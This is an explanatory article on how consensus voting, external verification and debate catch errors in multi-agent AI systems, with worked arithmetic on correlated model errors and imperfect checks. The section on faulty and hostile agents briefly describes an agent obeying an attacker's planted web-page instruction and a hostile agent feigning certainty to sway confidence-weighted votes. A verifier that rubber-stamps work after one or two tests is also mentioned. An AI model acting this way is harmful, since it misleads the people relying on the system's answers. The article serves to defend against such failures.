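# Combining consensus, external verification and debate to make multi-agent AI systems reliable

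## What are consensus, external verification and debate?

A multi-agent AI system is a computer program in which several language models, or several copies of one, share a job. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) defines it as a set of model instances that each hold a separate conversation while ordinary code coordinates them. Each instance is an agent with a role, a task and often tools such as web search, and other parts of the system use its output.

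Language models sometimes produce false statements that read like true ones. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one of their own doctoral dissertations and got three different wrong titles. In a multi-agent system, a false statement like that becomes the next agent's input.

Builders of these systems have three main ways to catch such errors. Consensus compares several agents' answers and treats agreement as a sign that the answer is right. External verification checks an answer against something other than the agents' opinions, such as a document, a database or the result of running the agents' code. In a debate, agents read and criticise one another's answers before the system settles on one. The three dissertation titles would have failed a consensus check because no two of them matched. If the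 chatbot had given the same wrong title three times, comparing the answers would not have revealed the error, and someone would have had to check the university library's catalogue.

### One briefing, checked three ways

Suppose a charity asks a multi-agent system for a short briefing on when the lease on its office boiler ends, what to replace the boiler with, and what the replacement will cost over ten years. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a suitable layout, in which a lead agent plans the work, several search agents look things up in parallel, the lead agent combines their findings, and a citation agent matches the claims to sources. Say the draft gives 31 March 2028 as the end of the lease, recommends a heat pump, and puts the ten-year cost at £64,000.

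To check the draft by consensus, the system asks, say, five agents the same questions. In a majority vote, they answer without seeing one another's work, and the system takes the most frequent answer. In discussed agreement, they talk until a set share of them accept one answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested shares of more than 50%, more than 66% and 100%. If four agents give 31 March and one gives 30 June, the March date stands. If all five favour the heat pump, that recommendation stands too, though their agreement may reflect little more than a shared leaning. The agents may not reach a majority on the total, because each can pick its own energy price and arrive at a different figure.

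With external verification, a program, or an agent with access to the file, would compare the date in the lease with the date in the draft. A script would redo the arithmetic for the total, and a lookup would compare the energy price with the supplier's published tariff. The choice of heat pump is harder to verify, because the system can confirm that the model is still on sale and that the planning rules allow it, but no record shows which heat pump is the right choice.

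In a debate, one agent might defend the heat pump while another argues that the building has poor insulation or that the charity may move in four years. The defender replies, and after one or more rounds a judge, a vote or the agents' own agreement settles the outcome. Debate can also help correct the total if a critic notices that the draft counted the installation twice. It is little help with the date unless one of the agents quotes the lease.

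*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of debate. One early paper has the agents argue towards a common final answer, another does not require them to agree, and a third puts a judge in charge. The review itself counts an exchange as debate only if at least two agents discuss the same task and can put opposing arguments. It excludes both one-way feedback, such as a reviewer returning a list of faults and never getting a reply, and a single agent reflecting on its own work.

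Many debates end in a vote, so a single system can use both methods at once. The order matters, because agreement means less once the agents have read one another. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then after reading each other's verdicts and reasons. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy moved by less than a percentage point. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous. (The figures cover the 291 pieces of code, out of 600, on which all seven models gave readable verdicts throughout, and these were easier than the rest.)

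*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, says that agreement resting purely on mutual persuasion "adds confidence without adding evidence". *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making agents' reasoning auditable, goes further and treats a debate among similar agents as roughly equivalent to one agent. That conclusion rests on an acknowledged modelling assumption, not a proof.

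### Why a second model's review is another opinion

A common safeguard is to have a second model review the first one's draft. This reviewer is a model judge, a language model that scores outputs or chooses among them. If it relies only on the draft and its own training, its verdict is another unverified judgment. If both models learned the same wrong end date for a standard lease, the reviewer will approve the briefing with the error in it.

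Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others. A judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it shared the mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a different kind of automated judge and also found correlated errors.

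Agreement among judges is still some evidence that they are right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine models with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. The models' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

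Some second opinions are also better than others. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh conversation, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. The gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one, because two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside reviewers, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. The study is small and has a single author.

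Song lists four ways a reviewer can be independent: it has not seen the conversation that produced the draft, it has not reviewed the draft before, it is not subordinate to the writer, and it is a different model. All four concern where the opinion comes from, so a reviewer could meet them all without opening the lease. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying claims in networks of agents, describes the resulting regress, in which measuring how good a judge is requires either true answers or a stronger judge, which must then be measured too.

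A review becomes external verification when the reviewer gets outside evidence and uses it. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes an agent that checks draft replies to customers. The agent compares product claims with the company's knowledge base, which is external verification. In the same pass, it assesses the tone against brand guidelines, which is still an opinion. Anthropic warns that a verifier will rubber-stamp the output if its only criterion is whether the output is good. A verifier with access to tools may also check too little. In a failure Anthropic calls "early victory", the verifier runs one or two tests, sees them pass and approves the work.

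A check that uses outside evidence can still be wrong. The external signal in Shu's experiment came from running each piece of code on a fixed fifth of its test cases. This could miss a bug that showed up only in the other four-fifths, but code could not pass the cases that were run just by looking plausible. The number that matters for any such check is its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts.

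### Facts, judgements and chains of reasoning

How a claim can be checked depends on the kind of claim it is. The lease's end date is a factual output, so a record or other source can settle it. The recommendation is a subjective output, because competent people who know all the facts could still choose differently depending on how they weigh the upfront cost against carbon emissions. The ten-year total is a reasoning-chain output. It depends on many steps, and a single error can make it wrong even if every other step is sound.

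*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes a similar distinction between objective and subjective items. Human and model judges converged sharply on items with a stable, verifiable answer. But when items called for advice suited to a person's situation, the model judges gave too little weight to matters such as affordability and reassurance, or their scores did not respond to them at all. Five agents can therefore be unanimous about the heat pump and all neglect something the charity's staff would have raised first.

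*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to keep recall apart from reasoning, too. The study had 12 models rate their own work on 38 tasks and examined which ratings predicted failure. Ratings of ability and confidence were the most informative on tasks that mainly needed recall, while reported effort was the most informative on tasks heavy in reasoning. So a warning sign that works for the lease date may work less well for the total.

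A single document, or even a single sentence, can contain all three kinds of claim. "The heat pump is the cheapest sensible option from April 2028" includes a date, a calculation ("cheapest") and a judgement ("sensible"). The claims also depend on one another. If the charity must pay a penalty for ending the lease early, a wrong end date produces a wrong total, which may change the recommendation. A single vote on whether the briefing is good would not show where the error began.

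### Accuracy, yield and the withheld answer

When a system can withhold uncertain answers, its performance takes two numbers to describe. Accuracy is the share of returned answers that are right, and yield is the share of requests that get an answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, call yield "coverage" and use two hypothetical models to show how far accuracy and yield can diverge. OpenAI published real results of the same form for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

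| Model | Withheld | Right | Wrong | Yield | Accuracy of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (OpenAI) | 52% | 22% | 26% | 48% | 46% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 1% | 24% | 75% | 99% | 24% |
| Cautious imaginary model (Zhang and colleagues) | 95% | 4.95% | 0.05% | 5% | 99% |
| Bold imaginary model (Zhang and colleagues) | 20% | 72% | 8% | 80% | 90% |

OpenAI defines "accuracy" as the share of all questions that a model gets right. By that measure the older o4-mini is slightly ahead, but it also made nearly three times as many errors as the newer model because it almost never declined to answer. In the imaginary example, the bold model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about, so the cautious model's 99% does not show that it is the better judge of its own answers. To compare the two fairly, we would have to measure them at the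 same yield.

Errors can disappear from a system's output in two ways, and Zhang and colleagues separate them with a simple count:

errors left = errors at the start − (errors corrected − right answers broken) − errors withheld

Suppose 20 of 100 briefings give the wrong lease date. One system looks up the correct date in each lease. It fixes 12 of the wrong dates but misreads one lease and replaces a right date with a wrong one. It returns all 100 briefings with 9 errors, so its accuracy is 91% and its yield 100%. Another system holds back any briefing on which its agents disagree, because disagreement is a reason to doubt a date but doesn't supply the correct one. It stops 12 wrong dates and 10 right ones, and returns 78 briefings with 8 errors. The charity receives one fewer wrong date than from the first system, but accuracy is slightly lower, at about 90%, and 22 requests go unanswered.

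The two effects are easy to confuse in published results. Zhang and colleagues examined a training method that rewards models for abstaining when unsure, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. About 84% of the answers the trained models withheld would have been wrong. Models without this training did equally well when a good confidence estimate decided which answers to withhold. The trained models differed in that they answered more questions correctly.

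### The advice in circulation

Engineers who build these systems have rules of thumb for choosing a method. One set recommends a majority vote among different models that don't communicate for fact-checking and for classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam. For security analysis, code review and high-stakes content moderation, it recommends an adversarial debate, in which one agent proposes, a second attacks and a third judges. For complex jobs, it recommends a hierarchy in which a planner divides the work, workers do the pieces, and a validator sends back whatever fails. In another pattern, several agents attempt the same task and the weakest results are eliminated, which requires a fast test to tell good results from bad.

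These claims need to be tested, and some already look doubtful. A common argument for voting assumes that models err independently, but Kim and colleagues found that they do not. The argument is that if a model invents an answer 20% of the time, the chance that three models all invent the same one is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

It is also uncertain whether voting suits factual questions. Kaesberg and colleagues found that reaching agreement through discussion beat voting by 2.8 points on knowledge tests, but voting won by 13.2 points on reasoning tests, which is nearly the opposite of the advice. However, the result comes from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in early 2025, and nearly all of voting's lead came from two of the three reasoning tests. The agents also talked before they voted, so the experiment did not test the blind vote that the engineers have in mind.

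The advice about hierarchies leaves open whether the validator is a set of unit tests or another language model. Unit tests give the hierarchy an external check, while a language model that sees only the workers' output gives it a second opinion. The advice on debate has a similar problem in code review, because a test suite can often run the code that the agents would otherwise argue about.

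## When does a majority vote make an answer more reliable?

The usual argument for voting goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In its simplest form, several people choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each person has the same better-than-even chance of being right and errs independently of the others. The majority in a group of three is then right more often than one person, the majority in a group of five is right more often still, and the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is wrong more often than right, a larger group makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

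### The arithmetic of independent votes

Take an odd number n of agents, each wrong with probability q. The majority is wrong when more than half of the agents are wrong, and the binomial formula adds up the ways in which that can happen:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of wrong agents, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. With five agents and a 5% error rate, the chance that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Adding the cases of four and five wrong agents brings the total to about 0.12%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design for business systems, gives 0.11% for the same case. Both figures assume that the agents' errors are independent.

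*Multi-Agent System Reliability*, by Alex Ewerlöf, lists consensus among four patterns for making agent systems dependable. If three agents each have a 20% error rate, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of them are. Exactly two are wrong 9.6% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) and all three 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, about half the error rate of one agent. The argument for voting given earlier arrives at 0.8%, a 25-fold improvement, because it counts only the cases where all three are wrong.

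The table gives the chance of a wrong majority for other cases.

| Error rate of each agent | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.12% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |

Voting helps accurate agents most. At a 40% error rate, nine agents still get more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

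These figures hold only if wrong agents all give the same wrong answer, as they must when there are only two options. A question like "When does the lease end?" has many possible wrong answers. If two of three agents are wrong but name different dates, no date has a majority and the system can withhold the answer. If two wrong agents give the same answer 60% of the time, as Kim and colleagues found, the 9.6% of cases with exactly two wrong agents would split into 5.8% with a wrong majority and 3.8% with no majority.

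When there are more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a bound for this case. They assume N agents that answer independently and have the same probabilities of giving each of K possible answers. The margin Δ is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most popular wrong one. If Δ is positive and N is greater than K/Δ², then

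P(right answer wins) ≥ 1 − exp(−N × (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

The right answer only has to be more popular than each rival, and with enough agents even a small lead makes a correct result nearly certain. The number of agents needed grows with the square of 1/Δ, so halving the lead requires four times as many. The bound is very conservative. If there are four options, and the right one draws 40% of answers and the runner-up 30%, the bound gives no guarantee until there are more than 400 agents, but by then the right answer already wins about 99% of the time. For a panel of five, the binomial sum is the better guide.

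### Errors that agents share

Both calculations depend on an agent's chance of being right on the particular question, but a benchmark score is an average over many questions. Two models can therefore both score 80% and gain different amounts from voting. If a model has an 80% chance of being right on every question, repeated sampling and voting push its score towards 100%. If it always answers four-fifths of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong, its score stays at 80% however many samples vote.

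Real models fall between the two. Choi and colleagues compared one run of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a vote among five copies of it. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 99.0% on 100 arithmetic problems, but only from 78.7% to 79.4% on 272 questions in professional medicine. If every question had been equally hard and every wrong answer the same, the binomial formula would have given about 95% for arithmetic and 93% for medicine. Arithmetic accuracy was higher than this estimate, probably because calculation errors lead to different wrong numbers, so the right one can win with two votes out of five. In medicine, the copies seem to have repeated the same mistakes. The contrast between subjects was weaker for the other small model in the comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, which gained nearly eight points on the medical questions.

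A majority vote can't correct a false belief that all the agents share, so such beliefs set a minimum error rate. Suppose that all agents believe the same false thing on 5% of questions and err independently 5% of the time on the rest. One agent is then wrong 9.75% of the time. A majority vote of five agents is wrong 5.1% of the time and a vote of nine 5.0%, but adding more agents can't bring the rate below 5%. For example, if every agent learned that leases of this type run for five years, and the charity signed one for four, a hundred agents would still vote for the wrong end date.

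Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a large group gets the same question wrong. If all the models are wrong together on a share β of questions, no method that selects one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. This limit applies to votes and to routers, which choose one model for each question. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 missed the same 17 of the 330 problems, so β was 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. The limit for a majority vote is lower, because the vote can fail even when some of the models are right.

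Kim and colleagues also analysed a larger leaderboard, with 349 models rather than the 71 behind the 60% figure. Most of its 12,032 questions had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. But on the smaller leaderboard, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, even though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

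Some of this agreement on wrong answers comes from the questions, because a well-designed wrong option attracts everyone who half-knows the subject. A majority vote still fails when most voters make the same mistake, whatever the cause.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

The effective number of votes puts a figure on this overlap. It uses a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys, in which neighbours tend to give similar answers:

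effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

The Greek letter φ (phi) stands for the correlation between two agents' mistakes, with each question scored 1 if the agent was wrong and 0 if it was right. φ is 0 if two agents are wrong together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. The formula uses the average φ over all pairs of agents. Nine agents count as nine votes when φ is 0 and as one vote when it is 1. For any φ above 0, the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/φ, however many agents join.

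Kohli applied the formula to the nine-model panel described earlier. On the main test of 1,000 sentence pairs, the average φ was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Panels of five of these models were worth about 1.96 votes on average. Kohli repeated the test on two more language-inference datasets and on RewardBench, in which a judge picks the better of two replies, with 1,000 items each.

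| Dataset | Effective votes of the nine models | Accuracy of their vote | Best single model | Accuracy predicted for independent votes | Effective votes of ten human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 5.79 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 4.78 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 4.03 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | not measured |

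On the main test, the vote beat the best model by 0.2 points, a difference within the noise, and it lost to the best model on the other three datasets. It beat the average panel member, whose accuracy on the main test was about 67.5%. A vote therefore helps protect a builder who doesn't know which model is best from relying on a weak one. A builder with a few hundred checked answers could find a strong model and perhaps do without the panel.

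The vote was more reliable when it was unanimous. Unanimous verdicts covered 319 of the 1,000 main items and were right 90.9% of the time. On the other 681 items, the vote was right 63.1% of the time.

More sophisticated ways of counting the votes helped little. Kohli tried weighting each model by its accuracy, and a standard method that estimates each voter's reliability without knowing the right answers. Across the four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the prediction for independent votes. A third method, which gives less weight to models whose errors overlap, closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the vote worse on AlphaNLI. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation, leaving 1.94 effective votes on the main test.

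The language-inference items are a harsh test because people disagree about many of them. Kohli chose a third of the items from those that most divided the 100 human annotators, and at least 80 annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 main items. On those 179, the nine models were worth 2.67 votes, which is better but still far from nine. Of the 51 items that every model got "wrong", 36 came from the most disputed third, so some of these mistakes are readings that a sizeable minority of people share. But the effective number of votes was no higher on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

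Human annotators did much better, with ten labels worth four to six effective votes. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kohli drew the ten labels for each item from the pool of 100, treating the annotators as interchangeable, and that same pool defined the right answer. The models were scored against a human majority that didn't include their own votes.

The effective number summarizes correlations between pairs of agents, so it can't by itself predict how a vote will turn out. In an artificial case, three agents each err on half of the questions and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated, so the formula gives three full votes. If all three agents are wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one is wrong on each of the rest, the majority is wrong 25% of the time. If exactly two are wrong on each of three-quarters of the questions and none on the rest, the majority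 is wrong 75% of the time. Chen found a milder version of this problem in real data. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, but they did so on 5.2%. Learning how often a panel fails requires testing the whole panel on questions with known answers.

### What a mixed panel buys

Copies of one model can repeat its mistakes, but using models from different companies has by itself shown only a small benefit. In Chen's tests on 15 models, the average correlation of errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families on a mixture of subjects. On a harder set, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 across families. Kohli found a similarly small difference, and the three most correlated pairs in that panel were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most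 correlated. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

Model family matters more when one family dominates the panel. Suppose five of seven agents are versions of the same model. They can win every vote alone, although their five votes may carry little more information than one. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, proposes that each family settle on one answer and cast a single vote. The advantage of this method disappears when all the families are the same size.

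A mixed panel can also lose accuracy by letting in weaker models. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) formed every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models and compared each trio's vote with its best member. The vote was more accurate in 9.95% of trios on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that required combining several documents. On the last test, Kim counted how many members were right, because free-form answers are hard to match. In practice a builder has to guess which member is best. When Kim picked the best member using half of the questions and scored it on the other half, the vote beat it more often, but still in only about 16%, 13% and 3% of trios.

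In every trio, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed, and a better method could have used that knowledge. But the two weaker members outvoted a correct best member roughly three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one. A 15-model vote in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also did worse than the best model, scoring 84.3% against 90.5%, because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

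These comparisons include many lopsided panels that nobody would choose. Selecting for difference among equally capable models works better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' replies together. Replies with similar wording and structure compress well as a pair. After correcting for length and mix of characters, they picked the five-model panels whose members differed most and tested them on ten unrelated benchmarks.

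Under a three-out-of-five rule, these carefully selected panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from other panels of the same ability. Right answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4. When the rule required four matching votes, the selected panels answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they did answer.

### Disagreement in a reliable panel

Most systems that vote also use the split as a warning, and withhold or recheck an answer when the agents disagree. With a large panel, such a rule can reject many good answers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out how often independent agents will visibly disagree on a question with two possible answers. They count a panel as split when at least two agents stand on each side. For n agents that are each right with probability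 p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of a split is

P(split) = 1 − q^(n−1) × (np + q) − p^(n−1) × (nq + p)

The two subtracted terms cover the panels in which at most one agent dissents. Both shrink as the panel grows, so a large panel is almost certain to split, even when its majority is almost certain to be right. With 20 agents that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet the panel splits in 61% of cases. A system that withheld every split answer would discard most of its answers and gain almost no accuracy.

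When agents are less accurate, split votes can become more common than correct majorities. This happens with 14 or more agents if each is right 70% of the time, and with 6 or more if each is right 60% of the time. It never happens, at any panel size, if each is right at least 80% of the time. The two events overlap, since a split panel can still have a correct majority.

The size of the majority indicates an answer's reliability better than whether any agent dissents. With 14 agents that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. The threshold for withholding an answer should therefore depend on the number of agents and their accuracy.

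These results describe ideal voters and use no data from real models. They are useful in practice as a baseline. If a panel disagrees less than independent agents would, its members may be making the same mistakes. Nine independent agents with the average accuracy of Kohli's panel would all be correct on about 3% of items, while Kohli's nine models were all correct on 29%. Easy items account for some of this difference, as Sasahara and colleagues warn, so the comparison suggests shared errors only after adjusting for item difficulty.

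### Faulty and hostile agents

So far we have assumed that every agent is trying to answer correctly. But an agent can crash, return garbage, or obey an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page. Engineers of distributed computer systems have long studied how many faulty members a group can tolerate. They call a fault "Byzantine" if the faulty member may do anything, including telling different members different things.

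Suppose a system must tolerate up to f faulty agents. If a trusted program collects exactly one vote from each agent, 2f + 1 agents are enough, because the f + 1 non-faulty agents outnumber the f faulty ones. For example, the system needs five agents to tolerate two hostile ones.

Without a trusted collector, agents have to reach agreement by sending messages to one another, and the classical requirement rises from 2f + 1 agents to 3f + 1. Three agents are then too few to tolerate one faulty agent. If B tells A that the lease ends in March, but C reports that B told it June, A can't tell whether B gave two different answers or C is lying about what it heard. A fourth agent's report of what B said can help A decide. Many multi-agent systems have a coordinating program that gathers the answers, so they need only 2f + 1 agents as long as that program works correctly.

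Both thresholds assume that the honest agents have the right answer. When honest agents can also make mistakes, the vote tolerates fewer hostile ones. In the earlier example of five agents with a 5% error rate, the majority was wrong 0.12% of the time. If one agent turns hostile and always votes for a wrong answer, three of the other four must be right, and the vote fails 1.4% of the time. If two turn hostile, all three of the others must be right, and the vote fails 14% of the time. The system still meets the 2f + 1 requirement, but it is less reliable than a single honest agent, which is wrong 5% of the time.

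Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, report that language-model agents can exceed the classical limit. In their experiments, groups of seven agents often reached the right answer even when six were faulty. Their best method uses a confidence signal from inside each model to favour the answer with the highest average confidence. When every agent could see every other, this method got all ten mathematics questions and all ten safety questions right.

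Those questions came from a set that strong models tend to get right and weak ones wrong, and the "faulty" agents were weaker models. A weak model that answers badly is easier to spot than an attacker that chooses its lies. The version of the method that simply asks agents how confident they are would be easy for such an attacker to exploit, since it can claim to be certain. Even without an attacker, that version got only three of the ten safety questions right.

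## What can an external check establish that agreement cannot?

An external check can show that an answer is wrong even when every agent agrees on it. For example, if all the agents give the same wrong end date for a charity's lease, a vote can't correct the mistake, but a program that reads the signed lease can, because the printed date doesn't depend on what the agents believe.

Most external checks still depend partly on judgment. Someone has to decide what to check and what to check it against, and in a multi-agent system another agent often makes those decisions. That agent may choose the document, copy out the figure or write the test, and a mistake in any of these steps can let a wrong answer pass.

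### From proof checkers to model judges

The table ranks six kinds of check, starting with those that depend least on a model's opinion.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or type system | The formal statement follows from the axioms, or the program never mixes up kinds of value | Whether the statement or the types express what the user meant |
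| Unit tests or recalculation | The code gave the expected results on the cases run, or the sum is right for these inputs | All other cases, and whether the expected results and inputs are right |
| Schema check or database lookup | The answer has the required form, or it matches the record | Whether the record is correct, current and the relevant one |
| Comparison with a retrieved source | A passage appears to support the claim | Whether the source is right and the comparing model read it properly |
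| Real-world outcome | The predicted result happened | Whether the answer was the reason, and whether it would happen again |
| Trained verifier or model judge | The answer looks like ones the model has learned to approve | Whether the answer is right |

A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Lean, a widely used one, lets authors leave placeholders for unproved steps and add their own axioms, so a report of a successful check should say whether the proof contains either. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof its model Claude wrote has no placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A type system gives a narrower guarantee. It can show that a program never adds a date to a price, whatever the input, but not that the price is correct.

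Proof checkers can have bugs too. Lean's release notes (2026) describe a bug, fixed in July, that let a specially built file get a false statement accepted as a theorem. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying that an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, had relied on this bug.

Unit tests run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They cover only those inputs, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. Similarly, if a script adds up the briefing's figures and gets the same £64,000 total, the addition is right, but the energy price it used may be out of date.

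A schema check tests only the form of an answer. It would reject 31 June 2028 as the end of the lease, because June has 30 days, but accept 30 June 2028, even though the lease ends in March. A database lookup would catch that error if the agent looks up the right lease and the record includes any later amendment. Lookups are also cheap, and in InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, deterministic checks outperformed paid models.

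Comparing an answer with a retrieved source still involves opinion, because a language model usually decides whether the passage supports the answer, even if the system checks each claim separately. The source may also be wrong. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which Weikuan Gu's team asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referenced retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. A check that only confirmed that each paper existed and contained the claim would have passed the answers that referenced retracted papers.

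Real-world outcomes, such as the charity's heating bills, are in one sense the most independent check, because no model's opinion affects them. But the bills arrive years after the briefing, and someone has to interpret them, since a low bill may reflect a mild winter. Outcomes are therefore more useful for finding out how well the faster checks work.

A trained verifier is a model that has learned to score answers from examples labelled right or wrong. The labels provide outside information about those examples but none about the new answer being scored. Like a model judge's verdict, the score is therefore only a prediction of whether the answer is right, though builders can measure the verifier's error rate.

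### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

A check can wrongly accept an answer or wrongly reject one. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the check, s the share of right answers that it accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. Then

P(an accepted answer is right) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The top line counts right answers that pass, and the bottom line counts everything that passes, which is also the yield.

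Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and the check accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. The check accepts 665 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. The system therefore returns 695 answers, a yield of 69.5%, and 95.7% of them are right.

On a harder task, the same agent might be right only 20% of the time. The check then accepts 190 of the 200 right answers and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. The yield falls to 27%, and only 70.4% of the returned answers are right, although the check's error rates have not changed.

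In both cases the check multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by s/f, which is 9.5. A weak agent starts from a worse ratio, so it needs a much stricter check to reach the same accuracy among accepted answers. For 99% of accepted answers to be right, with s still at 95%, the false acceptance rate f must be about 2.2% for the agent that is right 70% of the time and about 0.24% for the one that is right 20% of the time.

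A check can also make a system less reliable by rejecting correct answers. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied an agent that repaired real software, with a language model scoring each repair without running it. With one attempt per problem, the agent solved 32.5% of the problems. Discarding repairs that scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

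### Why trying again does not make accepted answers more accurate

When an answer fails the check, a system can generate new ones until one passes. This is called resampling, and it raises the yield. But if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, it doesn't change the accuracy of the answers that pass. On the harder task above, each attempt has a 19% chance of being right and accepted and an 8% chance of being wrong and accepted. The first answer to pass therefore has a 19 in 27, or 70.4%, chance of being right, no matter how many attempts it takes.

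Iyengar gives the general formula. If A is the chance that one attempt passes, which is ps + (1 − p)f, then

P(the system returns a right answer within N attempts) = (ps/A) × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but the first stays fixed and sets the ceiling.

| Attempts allowed | No answer | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Accuracy of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
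| 1 | 73.0% | 19.0% | 8.0% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 20.7% | 55.8% | 23.5% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 67.3% | 28.4% | 70.4% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 70.2% | 29.6% | 70.4% |

With 20 attempts, the system almost always returns an answer, but nearly three in ten of those answers are wrong. If the check never accepted a wrong answer, the system would return a right answer 98.5% of the time and otherwise return nothing. Resampling therefore works far better with a proof checker than with a few tests.

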